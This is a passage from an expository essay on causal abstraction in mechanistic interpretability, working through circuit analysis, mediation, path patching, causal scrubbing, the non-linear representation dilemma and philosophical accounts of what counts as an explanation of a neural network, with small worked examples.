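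Circuit analysis removes everything except a proposed circuit. Z is now 1 if we have cut all the other connections, and the equation requires the network to keep its normal answers on the inputs that belong to the behavior. In program A, we can cut the arrow from X3 to T and feed T a constant 0. The program still gives the same sum whenever X3 = 0, so the remaining arrows are a sufficient circuit for that behavior, but not for adding three arbitrary numbers.

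The whole network is also always a sufficient circuit, since there is nothing outside it to remove. Researchers therefore look for a minimal circuit, but the high-level equation doesn't require one.

### What passes through a part

An ablation usually tries one replacement for a part's activity. Mediation analysis with interchange interventions tries the values that the part takes on other inputs. When the input changes from x to x', the published paper defines three effects:

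```
Total    = output on x'                      − output on x
Indirect = output on x,  with part from x'   − output on x
Direct   = output on x', with part from x    − output on x
```

Take program A with S as the part, and change the inputs from 1, 2, 3 to 4, 5, 6. S goes from 3 to 9. The effects depend on whether the last step adds X3 to S or multiplies them:

| Effect | T = S + X3 | T = S × X3 |
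|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 − 6 = 9 | 54 − 9 = 45 |
| Indirect, through S | 12 − 6 = 6 | 27 − 9 = 18 |
| Direct, around S | 9 − 6 = 3 | 18 − 9 = 9 |

With addition, the indirect and direct effects add up to the total. With multiplication, their sum is 18 less than the total, because that 18 appears only when S and X3 change together. The preprint measures both effects backward from x' and would include the 18 in each, giving 36 and 27. Two studies may therefore report different percentages of an effect passing through a part only because they define the direct and indirect effects differently.

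Integrated gradients, a method for assigning credit to individual neurons, can divide an indirect effect among them. Geiger and colleagues point out that its scores add up to the effect of an interchange intervention if we use the copied values as the baseline. In the network that returns the larger number, changing Y1 and Y2 from (0, 2) to (4, 0) raised the output by 1, with Y1 contributing +2 and Y2 contributing −1. Copying the values gives the total directly, which is faster than computing the integrals.

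A part completely mediates the effect of the input if the indirect effect equals the total effect for every pair of inputs. Equality for one pair isn't enough. Changing the input from (1, 3) to (3, 1) doesn't change the output, and neither does copying Y1 and Y2 from (3, 1) into (1, 3), so both effects are 0. But when the input changes from (1, 3) to (5, 1), the total effect is 2 and the indirect effect is only 1.

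The high-level model for complete mediation is the chain input → part → output, with no arrow that bypasses the part. The published paper treats complete mediation and this chain as equivalent. The preprint claims only that the chain implies complete mediation, and a small network shows why the weaker claim is safer. Let X be 0 or 1:

```
H = X        K = ReLU(X − H − 1)        Y = H + K
```

K is 0 on both inputs, and it stays 0 when we copy H from one input to the other. Y therefore equals H in all these cases, and H completely mediates the effect of X. But if we set H to −1, K equals X and Y equals X − 1. Substituting for K gives Y = H + ReLU(X − H − 1), which has an arrow from X to Y that bypasses H. Complete mediation rules out such a bypass only for values of H that some input produces.

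A part of a network can mediate the input's entire effect on the output without being distinctive. In a network whose layers each receive input only from the previous one, every complete layer does this.

### Following one connection

Path patching tests a connection between two parts. The sender takes its value from a source input, the receiver responds, and the experimenter can freeze other parts at their values on the base input. Consider four neurons:

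```
H = X        F = 2·H        R = H + F        O = H + F + R
```

On the base input 1, they hold 1, 2, 3 and 6. On the source input 5, they hold 5, 10, 15 and 30. To isolate the arrow from the sender H to the receiver R, we freeze F and proceed in two steps:

1. Run the base with H = 5 from the source and F = 2 from the base, and record R = 5 + 2 = 7.
2. Run the base again and overwrite only R, with 7. H and F return to 1 and 2, so O is 1 + 2 + 7 = 10.

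Together, the two steps are a recursive interchange intervention. Other choices measure more routes:

| What we do | Output | Routes from H that change O |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | None |
| Patch H → R, with F frozen | 10 | H → R → O |
| Patch H → R, with F free | 18 | Also H → F → R → O |
| Copy H itself | 30 | All four |

Suppose a high-level model has R = 1.5·F and no arrow from H to R. It matches the network on every input, because F is always 2·H and R is always 3·H. But when we set H to 5 and freeze F at 2, the model gives R = 3, so the output should stay at 6. The network returns 10, so the model needs an arrow from H to R.

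Each of these experiments is called activation patching in at least one paper. In the preprint, Geiger and colleagues proposed treating that term as a synonym for interchange intervention. In the published version, they instead use "activation patch" for any intervention on a network's hidden activity.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing starts from a hypothesis about which parts of a network correspond to which variables of an algorithm. It then replaces activity wherever the hypothesis implies that this shouldn't matter:

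1. Pick a reference input.
2. For each part that the hypothesis matches with a variable, pick another input on which that variable has the same value. Take the part's activity from there, after treating the parts that feed into it in the same way.
3. For the remaining parts, take the activity from random inputs.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the network's average performance with its normal performance.

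In the equality network, our reference input is "pentagon, square; triangle, triangle". The hypothesis is that the first four neurons store only whether the left pair is equal. If so, replacing their values with those from any input with an unequal left pair should leave the output unchanged. The output does stay False.

Redwood Research tested a small language model's ability to continue repeated text. After "A B … A", for example, the model should predict B. A standard hypothesis about how its attention heads do this recovered only 35% of the performance. Letting information flow along several more routes raised the figure to 86%.

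The team also studied a small network that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. They hypothesized that three attention heads do the work. Two check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal and that the string starts with an opening one, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. On a scale where 100% is normal performance and 0% is the result of shuffling the correct answers, the scores were:

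| What the hypothesis specifies, besides the three heads | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Where the first two heads get their information | 88% |
| Where the third head gets its information | 84% |
| Both | 72% |

The most specific hypothesis scored lowest because it permits the most replacements, which can combine activity from up to 51 inputs in one run. A higher score can therefore mean that a hypothesis is more accurate or only that it is less specific.

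A few months later, a member of the team wrote in a comment that they no longer knew what numbers like these meant. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later said the group stopped working on interpretability because of the low scores. Another commenter reported that explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic did well on similar tests.

Geiger and colleagues observe that causal scrubbing uses the hypothesized algorithm only to choose inputs. Scrubbing never overwrites the algorithm's variables, so no intervention on the network corresponds to setting one of them. Geiger and colleagues therefore reduce scrubbing to the three-variable model for circuit analysis, in which Z is 1 if the network has been scrubbed.

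The restatement changes the test by scoring the share of runs in which the output stays the same, whereas Redwood Research compares averages. If a network's errors on two inputs are 0 and 1, and scrubbing turns them into 1 and 0, the average error is unchanged even though both outputs have changed.

The restatement also draws a separate random input for each unimportant connection, whereas Redwood Research uses one for all the unimportant parts that feed into the same step. Suppose two such parts hold X3 and −X3. With one random input, they cancel when added. With separate inputs, X3 might be 7 for the first part and 4 for the second, and together they would add 3 to the result.

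### One hypothesis, different verdicts

In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) found that each method they compared accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. Besides causal scrubbing and interchange interventions, they considered locally consistent abstractions, which check one step at a time. For each high-level variable, running the low-level step and then translating its result into high-level terms must give the same value as translating first and then running the high-level step.

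One of their examples is a hypothesis in which every variable stores everything it receives. We can build a version for the network that returns the larger number. Let the pair (Y1, Y2) correspond to a variable P that stores both inputs, and let the output be X1 if the first number in P is larger and X2 otherwise. This is the earlier bit model with P in place of the bit.

Scrubbing can replace Y1 and Y2 only with values from an input that has the same P, and the only such input is the original. The replacement therefore changes nothing, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. The hypothesis fails under an interchange intervention from (3, 1) into (1, 3), just as the bit model did, because this test also intervenes on the algorithm and can change the values of its variables.

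The local test rejects it for another reason. The inputs (1, 3) and (2, 4) both give the neuron values (0, 2), so no translation can recover both inputs from the neurons.

Two smaller examples distinguish the methods in a different way. In one, two neurons each copy the input and the output is their average, but the hypothesis includes only one of the neurons. In the other, the output is always 0 and a neuron stores whether the input is even, but the hypothesis is that the neuron stores the input's remainder after division by 3.

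| Hypothesis | Scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Local check on ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P stores both inputs | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Only one of two copies matters | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| An unused neuron stores the remainder | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The last two rows differ because scrubbing and interchange interventions compare final outputs, while the local check compares each step. All three hypotheses fail full causal abstraction, which also requires the intermediate values to match under interventions.

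The number of variables we change at once also matters. Jenner and colleagues describe a network with five copies of the test "is x from 5 to 10?" that returns the majority answer. A false hypothesis assigns "x ≥ 5" to two of the copies, "x ≤ 10" to two others and the full test to the fifth, and returns True if at least four of the five are true. It matches the network's output on every input and after every interchange intervention on a single copy.

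The hypothesis fails if we change two copies. When the base input is 7 and both "x ≥ 5" copies are taken from the input 1, the network still has three true copies out of five and returns True, but the algorithm needs four and returns False. Scrubbing also reveals the mistake. If the inputs 1, 7 and 18 are equally likely, the network normally returns True a third of the time, but only 11/48 of the time (about 23%) after scrubbing.

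Scrubbing can also be stricter than interchange interventions, because it treats every route through a network separately. The four-neuron network has four routes from H to O, so scrubbing may use four different values of H in one run. Path patching treats chosen routes separately, while an ordinary interchange intervention gives H the same value on every route. The number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis, and the computation needed for scrubbing grows with it.

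Jenner and colleagues argue that stricter tests aren't always better. Suppose a program simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, using 64-bit numbers, and the proposed explanation is the same program with 32-bit numbers. Each step agrees almost perfectly, so the local test finds only small errors. Over a long run, the rounding errors grow until the two simulations no longer resemble each other, and a test of the final output rejects the explanation even though it describes each step accurately.

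## Whether an abstraction is an explanation

A perfect score on any of these tests tells us that two models respond alike. To conclude that one explains the other, we need an argument, which we can write as three premises:

1. How a system computes is a matter of its causal structure.
2. Two models that agree under all matched interventions have the same causal structure at the coarser level.
3. A model that people can follow explains a system if it has the same causal structure.

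Geiger and colleagues describe mechanistic interpretability as the search for "intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications" of a network. In the argument's terms, an algorithm is faithful if interventions on it match interventions on the network, and intelligible if it is easy to follow. Critics dispute each of the argument's three premises.

### Does a rock run every program?

In the 1960s Hilary Putnam suggested that a physical system implements a computation if we can map its states to the computation's states so that the steps correspond. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, by this definition, almost any object implements any computation. For example, a rock warming in the sun might pass through three states. If we label them "inputs 1, 2, 3", "S = 3" and "T = 6", the rock counts as having run program A. If we relabel the second state "S' = 5", it counts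 as having run program B.

These labels cover a single run and leave open what the rock would have done if S had been 10. The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system running a computation must have a separate part for each part of the computation's state, and that the causal relations between the system's parts must match the computation's rules. To run program A, the rock would need one region for S, another for X3 and a third for T. Setting the first two regions to any pair of values would have to set the third to their sum, and no ordinary rock does that.

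Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this reply precise. On their account, a system implements a computation if we can redescribe the system in new variables, without losing detail, so that the computation is a constructive abstraction of the redescribed system. They leave open which redescriptions to allow. Their account relates two causal models, so anyone who claims that a brain or a rock implements an algorithm must first supply a causal model of the brain or the rock.

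They assume that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation, and note that some philosophers, such as Gualtiero Piccinini, deny this. The assumption seems safe for neural networks, because the questions researchers ask, such as which two numbers a network adds first, are about causes.

The harder problem is that the account may still be too generous. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with two circuits for the hierarchical equality task:

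```
Plain circuit:   B1 = (A1 = A2)    B2 = (A3 = A4)                  C = (B1 = B2)
Odd circuit:     D1 = (A1 = A2)    D2 = ((A1 = A2) = (A3 = A4))    C = D2
```

The odd circuit computes the whole answer in D2 and copies it to the output. Nothing depends on D1. But if we define B1 as D1, and B2 as (D1 = D2), we can recover D1 and D2 from the new variables, and the redescribed model is exactly the plain circuit. To set B1 to False, we set D1 to False and give D2 the new rule "A3 and A4 differ". The odd circuit therefore implements an algorithm that compares the two pairs separately and then compares the results, just as program A could count as program B when we allowed such edits.

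Geiger, Harding and Icard acknowledge the intuition that the odd circuit does not really work this way. They still accept the circuit as an implementation, and attribute the intuition to our views about what makes a good explanation. Their account thus keeps computation tied to causal structure, but relies more on the third premise.

### Getting something wrong

Implementation also affects what we can say a system represents. Geiger, Harding and Icard use three criteria. A part of a system represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses this information in its task, and the part can misrepresent it. In the plain circuit, B2 meets all three criteria for the property "the right pair is equal". It matches the property on every input, the output depends on it, and if we set it to False while the pair is equal, both B2 and the output are wrong.

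Misrepresentation is difficult to reconcile with exact matching. Suppose a network follows the plain circuit except that it treats a square and a pentagon as equal. We would like to call this a mistake. But if we write the exception into the rule for B2, the new algorithm matches the network perfectly, and judged against it the network makes no mistake.

We can call the network's answer a mistake only if we prefer the algorithm that matches the network less well. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest we might prefer it because the original algorithm is simpler, or because a larger system containing the network might treat the answer as an error and correct it. Neither reason comes from the condition for exact transformation.

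### Two inputs that are always equal

*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a valid abstraction can be wrong about causes. Its low-level model passes the first input to the output and ignores the second. (We leave out one variable that does not affect the output.) The high-level model is a chain of copies:

```
Low-level:    X3 = X1    X5 = X3
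High-level:   Y2 = Y1    Y3 = Y2
```

The only inputs allowed are (0, 0) and (1, 1). We translate X2 into Y1, X3 into Y2 and X5 into Y3, so the translation uses the input that the low-level model ignores. The results still match:

| Input (X1, X2) | Intervention | Low-level result, translated | High-level result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | X3 = 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
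| (1, 1) | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | X3 = 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0), not allowed | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

Someone who reads the high-level model this way would conclude that X2 determines the output. The author argues that the point of interpretability is to learn how a model works and use this knowledge to predict what it does on new inputs. Here the account of how the model works is wrong and leads to a wrong prediction on (1, 0).

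One commenter replied that an abstraction always holds relative to a set of inputs. If it holds for n inputs, we can build another low-level model that behaves the same on those inputs but differently on one more. A claim that an abstraction holds must therefore specify the inputs. Another commenter wanted to keep explanations that hold only on narrow sets of inputs, as long as they include the conditions under which they hold, in this case "X1 = X2".

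The author agreed that abstractions don't guarantee anything about new inputs and found this unsurprising. The condition "X1 = X2" would also make the predictions correct. But the author objects that the abstraction misdescribes the mechanism even on the two allowed inputs, and adding a condition doesn't change that.

The formal definition also rules out the false claim about X2. On the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), "take X2" and "take X1" are the same function, since both map (0, 0) to 0 and (1, 1) to 1. There is thus only one abstraction here, and it relates Y1 to the pair of inputs. The false claim comes from the formula we chose to write the function. If we treat X1 and X2 as separate variables and align Y1 with X2 alone, the definition requires us to test interventions on X2 alone. Setting X2 to 1 while X1 stays at 0 leaves the output at 0, so the abstraction fails.

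The puzzle therefore depends on ruling out the one intervention that would tell the inputs apart. Researchers can easily rule it out by accident. If the first person mentioned in every test sentence also has the longer name, no interchange intervention between these sentences can show whether a network tracks the order of the names or their length.

### When any network fits any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more general problem by allowing any invertible translation of each layer's activity. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

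1. We can list the possible inputs one after another, as with texts or digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
3. In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right output on every input.

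The theorem covers interchange interventions, including recursive ones. A network that returns True when two bits are both 1 shows how the proof works. The algorithm stores the first bit in V and returns "V and X2".

We give one hidden layer two new coordinates, P and Q. Each holds the number of the current input: 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1). P plays the role of V, which works because the input's number determines its first bit. Q is the spare coordinate.

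Now we copy P from the source (1, 1) to the base (0, 1). This gives P = 4 and Q = 2, a combination that no input produces, so we can choose which pattern of neuron activity it stands for. The algorithm returns True in this case, so we choose an unused pattern that makes the rest of the network return True. We make the same kind of choice for each of the twelve such combinations.

A different algorithm for the task stores whether the bits are equal and returns "V and X1". With the source (0, 0) and the base (1, 0), this algorithm returns True and the earlier one returns False. We can fit either algorithm to the same network by assigning the combination P = 1, Q = 3 to a pattern that leads to that algorithm's output.

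This also works with infinitely many inputs if we can list them, because we can then list the combinations too. The patterns of activity that lead to a given output are too many to list, so we never run out of unused ones, and the translation stays invertible.

Our twelve choices in effect build a table of the algorithm's answers into the translation, so the later layers of the network only need to be able to return both True and False.

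The assumptions do exclude some networks. In the handcrafted equality network, the first hidden layer is all zeros whenever both pairs are equal, whichever shapes they contain. Different inputs produce the same activity, so no translation can recover the first object from that layer. Even an unrestricted search can therefore rule out algorithms that need information the network has discarded.

### A perfect match with an untrained network

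In the example, the assumption that the network solves the task matters only when the base and the source are the same input, because P and Q then stand for the network's ordinary activity. A network that gets all four answers wrong could still match the algorithm on the 12 of 16 pairs whose inputs differ. With a thousand inputs, only a thousand of the million pairs use the same input twice, so a network that always answers wrongly could match the algorithm on 99.9% of pairs.

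Sutter and colleagues found such matches in practice. They replaced the rotation in Distributed Alignment Search with a reversible neural network, which can learn much more complicated translations. In one example of their language task, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which stores whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B.

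They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet for models of every size, the translation reached a perfect interchange intervention accuracy when the weights were still random. For the largest model, the results depended on the complexity of the translation:

| Translation | Before training | After training |
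|---|---|---|
| Reversible network with 8 layers | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Reversible network with 1 or 2 layers | Not perfect | Perfect |
| Linear | Far from perfect | Nearly perfect |

The equality task gave similar results. With linear translations, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original experiments. It stayed nearly perfect in all layers with reversible networks, so it no longer indicated where the network computes equality. An untrained network reached over 80%. Accuracy for the algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation, but Sutter and colleagues suspect that their reversible network was too small to find the match.

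Researchers therefore face a choice called the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear translations, they may miss variables that a network stores in some other way, but if they allow any translation, they learn almost nothing from finding one that works.

### Limits on the translation, and new inputs

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear translations. Geiger, Harding and Icard justify this choice by noting that later parts of a system can easily read out information stored linearly. They also know of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. But some smaller recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence do, storing each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the activity along that direction.

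The success of a method that assumes networks store variables linearly also can't justify that assumption. Throughout the largest model's training, the 8-layer reversible network was nearly perfectly accurate, while the linear translation's accuracy more closely followed the model's ability to do the task. This seems to favor the linear translation, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they cannot turn into a formal argument. They add that linear translations were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so these may also be learning part of the task.

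Another remedy is to weigh accuracy against complexity. Researchers had this debate before about probes, small models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activity. A powerful enough probe can learn the property by itself. Proposals included testing probes on meaningless control tasks and measuring how long a description each probe needs, but researchers did not agree on a standard.

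Testing on new inputs looks more promising. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the language task, accuracy on the test sentences was low. The translation had learned something about the training names rather than a general way of locating the order of names. Such a test has to be demanding, though, because the translations generalized to new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models.

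Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion from it. They read the proof as a method for controlling a network in terms of any suitable algorithm, and note that some of the translations the theorem guarantees were hard to find. In their view, an algorithm that a network truly implements can still be a poor explanation of it, and a good explanation must help predict what the network does on new inputs.

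I am less persuaded by the appeal to control. In the two-bit example, an experimenter who wants the output True can look up any pattern of activity that leads to True. Neither the algorithm nor the fact that it fits adds anything to this ability.

### Eleven algorithms for one small network

The number of algorithms that fit a network depends on what we require of a fit. We can count them for the task of deciding whether two bits are both 1, using algorithms with one yes-or-no variable V. Each algorithm has one rule for computing V from the bits and another for computing the output from V and the bits.

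There are 14 rules that don't always give V the same value. V and the two bits have eight combinations of values. Ordinary runs produce four of them, which fixes the final step's output for those four. Its output for the other four can be anything, so each rule has 2⁴ = 16 possible final steps. That makes 14 × 16 = 224 algorithms, or 112 if we ignore which value of V we call "yes". The final step ignores V in 7 of these, which leaves 105.

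With unrestricted translations, all 105 fit any network that meets the five assumptions. To see how much a linear limit helps, take the two-bit network from the experiments with Distributed Alignment Search, which returns True if H1 + H2 is above 1.8. We copy the activity along a single direction and try every angle. Eleven algorithms match the network on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs at some angle:

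| What V stores | Final steps that fit |
|---|---|
| X1 | V and X2; V and X1 and X2 |
| X2 | V and X1; V and X1 and X2 |
| X1 and X2 | V; V and X1; V and X2; V and (X1 or not X2); V and (X2 or not X1) |
| X1 and not X2 | X1 and X2 and not V |
| X2 and not X1 | X1 and X2 and not V |

The linear limit removes 94 of the 105 algorithms and leaves eleven. Most of the eleven fit only because we compare just the final output. At most angles, the intervention gives the neurons values that no input produces. If we allow only directions for which this never happens, two algorithms remain. One stores X1 and returns "V and X2", and the other stores X2 and returns "V and X1". They are compatible because both follow from an algorithm that stores the two bits separately.

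Sutter and colleagues cite related 2025 work by Maxime Méloux and others on identifiability, meaning whether a set of criteria singles out one explanation. In very small networks that compute logical functions, Méloux and others found several algorithms that aligned with the same network, and single algorithms that aligned with several parts of one network.

Two explanations of the same network can both be true when one algorithm is a coarser version of the other, made, for example, by dropping or merging variables. Having several explanations is a problem when the algorithms imply conflicting claims about what the network would do or what it stores in the same place. We then have to say which edits to the network count before we can speak of its causal structure at the coarser level, as in the second premise.

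### What-if questions

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) builds on the philosopher James Woodward's influential account of explanation. According to Woodward's 2003 book, an explanation must let us answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions about how the thing explained would have changed if the factors cited in the explanation had been different.

An exact abstraction is well suited to answering what-if questions about a network. We can use the equality algorithm to work out what the handcrafted network would return if its first four neurons held the values for an unequal pair. The bit model of the network that returns the larger number fails by this standard because it gives wrong answers when we intervene on the comparison. If an explanation only has to answer such questions, the third premise looks secure.

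But the odd circuit would then qualify too, and so would an algorithm that fits an untrained network through a table. One response is to count the translation as part of the explanation, because a reader needs it to turn a question about neurons into one about the algorithm's variables. In the construction with P and Q, the table needs an entry for each mixed pair of inputs, which comes to 81² − 81 = 6,480 entries for the 81 inputs of the equality task with three shapes. A rotation of 16 neurons is specified by 120 angles, however many inputs there are. People can follow the algorithm in both cases, but the table makes the whole explanation much longer.

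The length of a translation gives us a reason to prefer simple ones, and that reason doesn't depend on how networks store information. But we can't decide from length alone whether an abstraction is an explanation, because the reversible networks that matched untrained models were much shorter than a full table.

Geiger, Harding and Icard require more of an explanation than abstraction because of what people want to do with it. They think we could hardly demand more than an abstraction of the redescribed network if we cared only about one fixed network and a precisely defined set of inputs. But in practice, we see a small sample of a system's behavior and want to know about the rest. We may also want to predict what it will do after more training, and we often have only a vague idea of where a task begins and ends.

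Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If we explain this by saying that the child follows the plain circuit, we would expect the child to handle a pair of arrows too, as long as the child can tell up from down. If the child failed, we would conclude that the variable B2 had stood at most for sameness of faces, and never for sameness in general.

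The same reasoning applies to language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 experiment by Jing Huang and others, who located causal variables with only linear translations and used them to predict whether models would succeed on changed versions of a task. One version asked whether a price lies between two limits but stated the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The models tended to succeed when they had matched the new input to the algorithm they already used. This result is better evidence for an explanation than another high score on familiar inputs, because the prediction could have been wrong.

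Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead set requirements on the content of an explanation. An explanation should be about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. On this view, the odd circuit is hard to explain by the plain one, because no part of the odd circuit holds B2, which we defined by comparing D1 with D2, and its output depends on D2 alone.

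Someone who follows Woodward can reply that "really exists" needs a test, and that the best test is whether we can manipulate the variable. We can manipulate B2 in the odd circuit with a suitable edit. So the disagreement is again about which edits manipulate something in the circuit and which replace it with a new circuit. I think replacing the rule for D2 creates a new circuit, because the new rule contains the comparison of the right-hand pair that the edit was supposed to reveal.

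### Explaining one output

An algorithm that explains a whole network need not settle why the network gave a particular output. Suppose a network returns True if either of two neurons is active:

```
O = N1 or N2
```

This equation is an exact description. On an input that activates both neurons, switching off N1 or N2 alone leaves the output at True. If we look for causes by changing one neuron at a time, we find none. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) warns that interpretability experiments systematically miss causes when several of them are each enough to produce the effect.

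Beckers defines three kinds of explanation for a single outcome and illustrates them with a bank. The bank grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings − 225,000 > 0

and an applicant's savings are 30% of income plus an initial deposit. Applicants with savings of more than 1,000,000 also rent a safety deposit box. Everyone who has a box therefore gets a loan, and a system trained on past applications might learn to predict loans from boxes. But renting a box would not help an applicant get a loan.

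A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee the outcome. Savings of 45,001 guarantee a loan at any income. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 also lead to a loan, because they produce savings of 40,000. But if an applicant is told only about the income and deposit, and then spends 20,000 of the savings, the bank will refuse the loan. Beckers therefore requires an explanation to list the variables that people must leave alone, in this case the savings.

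A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different outcome. Suppose the bank turns down an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. To get the loan, the applicant would need an income of just over 100,000 if savings stayed fixed, or just over 85,000 if savings rose with income. Both explanations are correct, but they hold different things fixed. (Beckers uses the round numbers, at which the formula gives exactly 0 and the bank would still refuse.)

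An actual cause is part of a sufficient explanation that contains nothing superfluous, and replacing its value with some other value would make the explanation insufficient. This definition correctly identifies both neurons as causes in the network with two active neurons. N1 being active guarantees the output whatever N2 does, but N1 being inactive does not. The same reasoning applies to N2.

The definition also handles chains in which dependence breaks down. In another of Beckers's examples, a fire sets off the sprinklers, which put it out and save the building:

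```
sprinklers = fire        building burns down = fire and not sprinklers
```

The sprinklers depend on the fire, and once there is a fire, the building's survival depends on the sprinklers. But its survival does not depend on the fire, since the building would also have survived without one. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* reports that dependence generally fails to carry over along chains in neural networks too, which makes it risky to assemble a circuit from separately tested links. Beckers does not count the fire as a cause of the building's survival. The absence of a fire would have explained the survival better, because without a fire the building survives whether or not the sprinklers work.

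Beckers also distinguishes explaining a model's output from advising someone what to do about it. Explaining the output concerns only the model, whose inputs we can change one at a time. Advice also depends on how the inputs affect one another in the world, as income affects savings. He defines several versions of sufficiency, counterfactual dependence and causation, some stricter than others. He proves that the versions of each concept are equivalent when the inputs don't affect one another and the causal model contains only inputs and an output. They can differ once the causal model includes variables in between, as it does in interpretability research. A researcher who says that a certain neuron caused an output should therefore also say which other neurons they assume nobody has intervened on.
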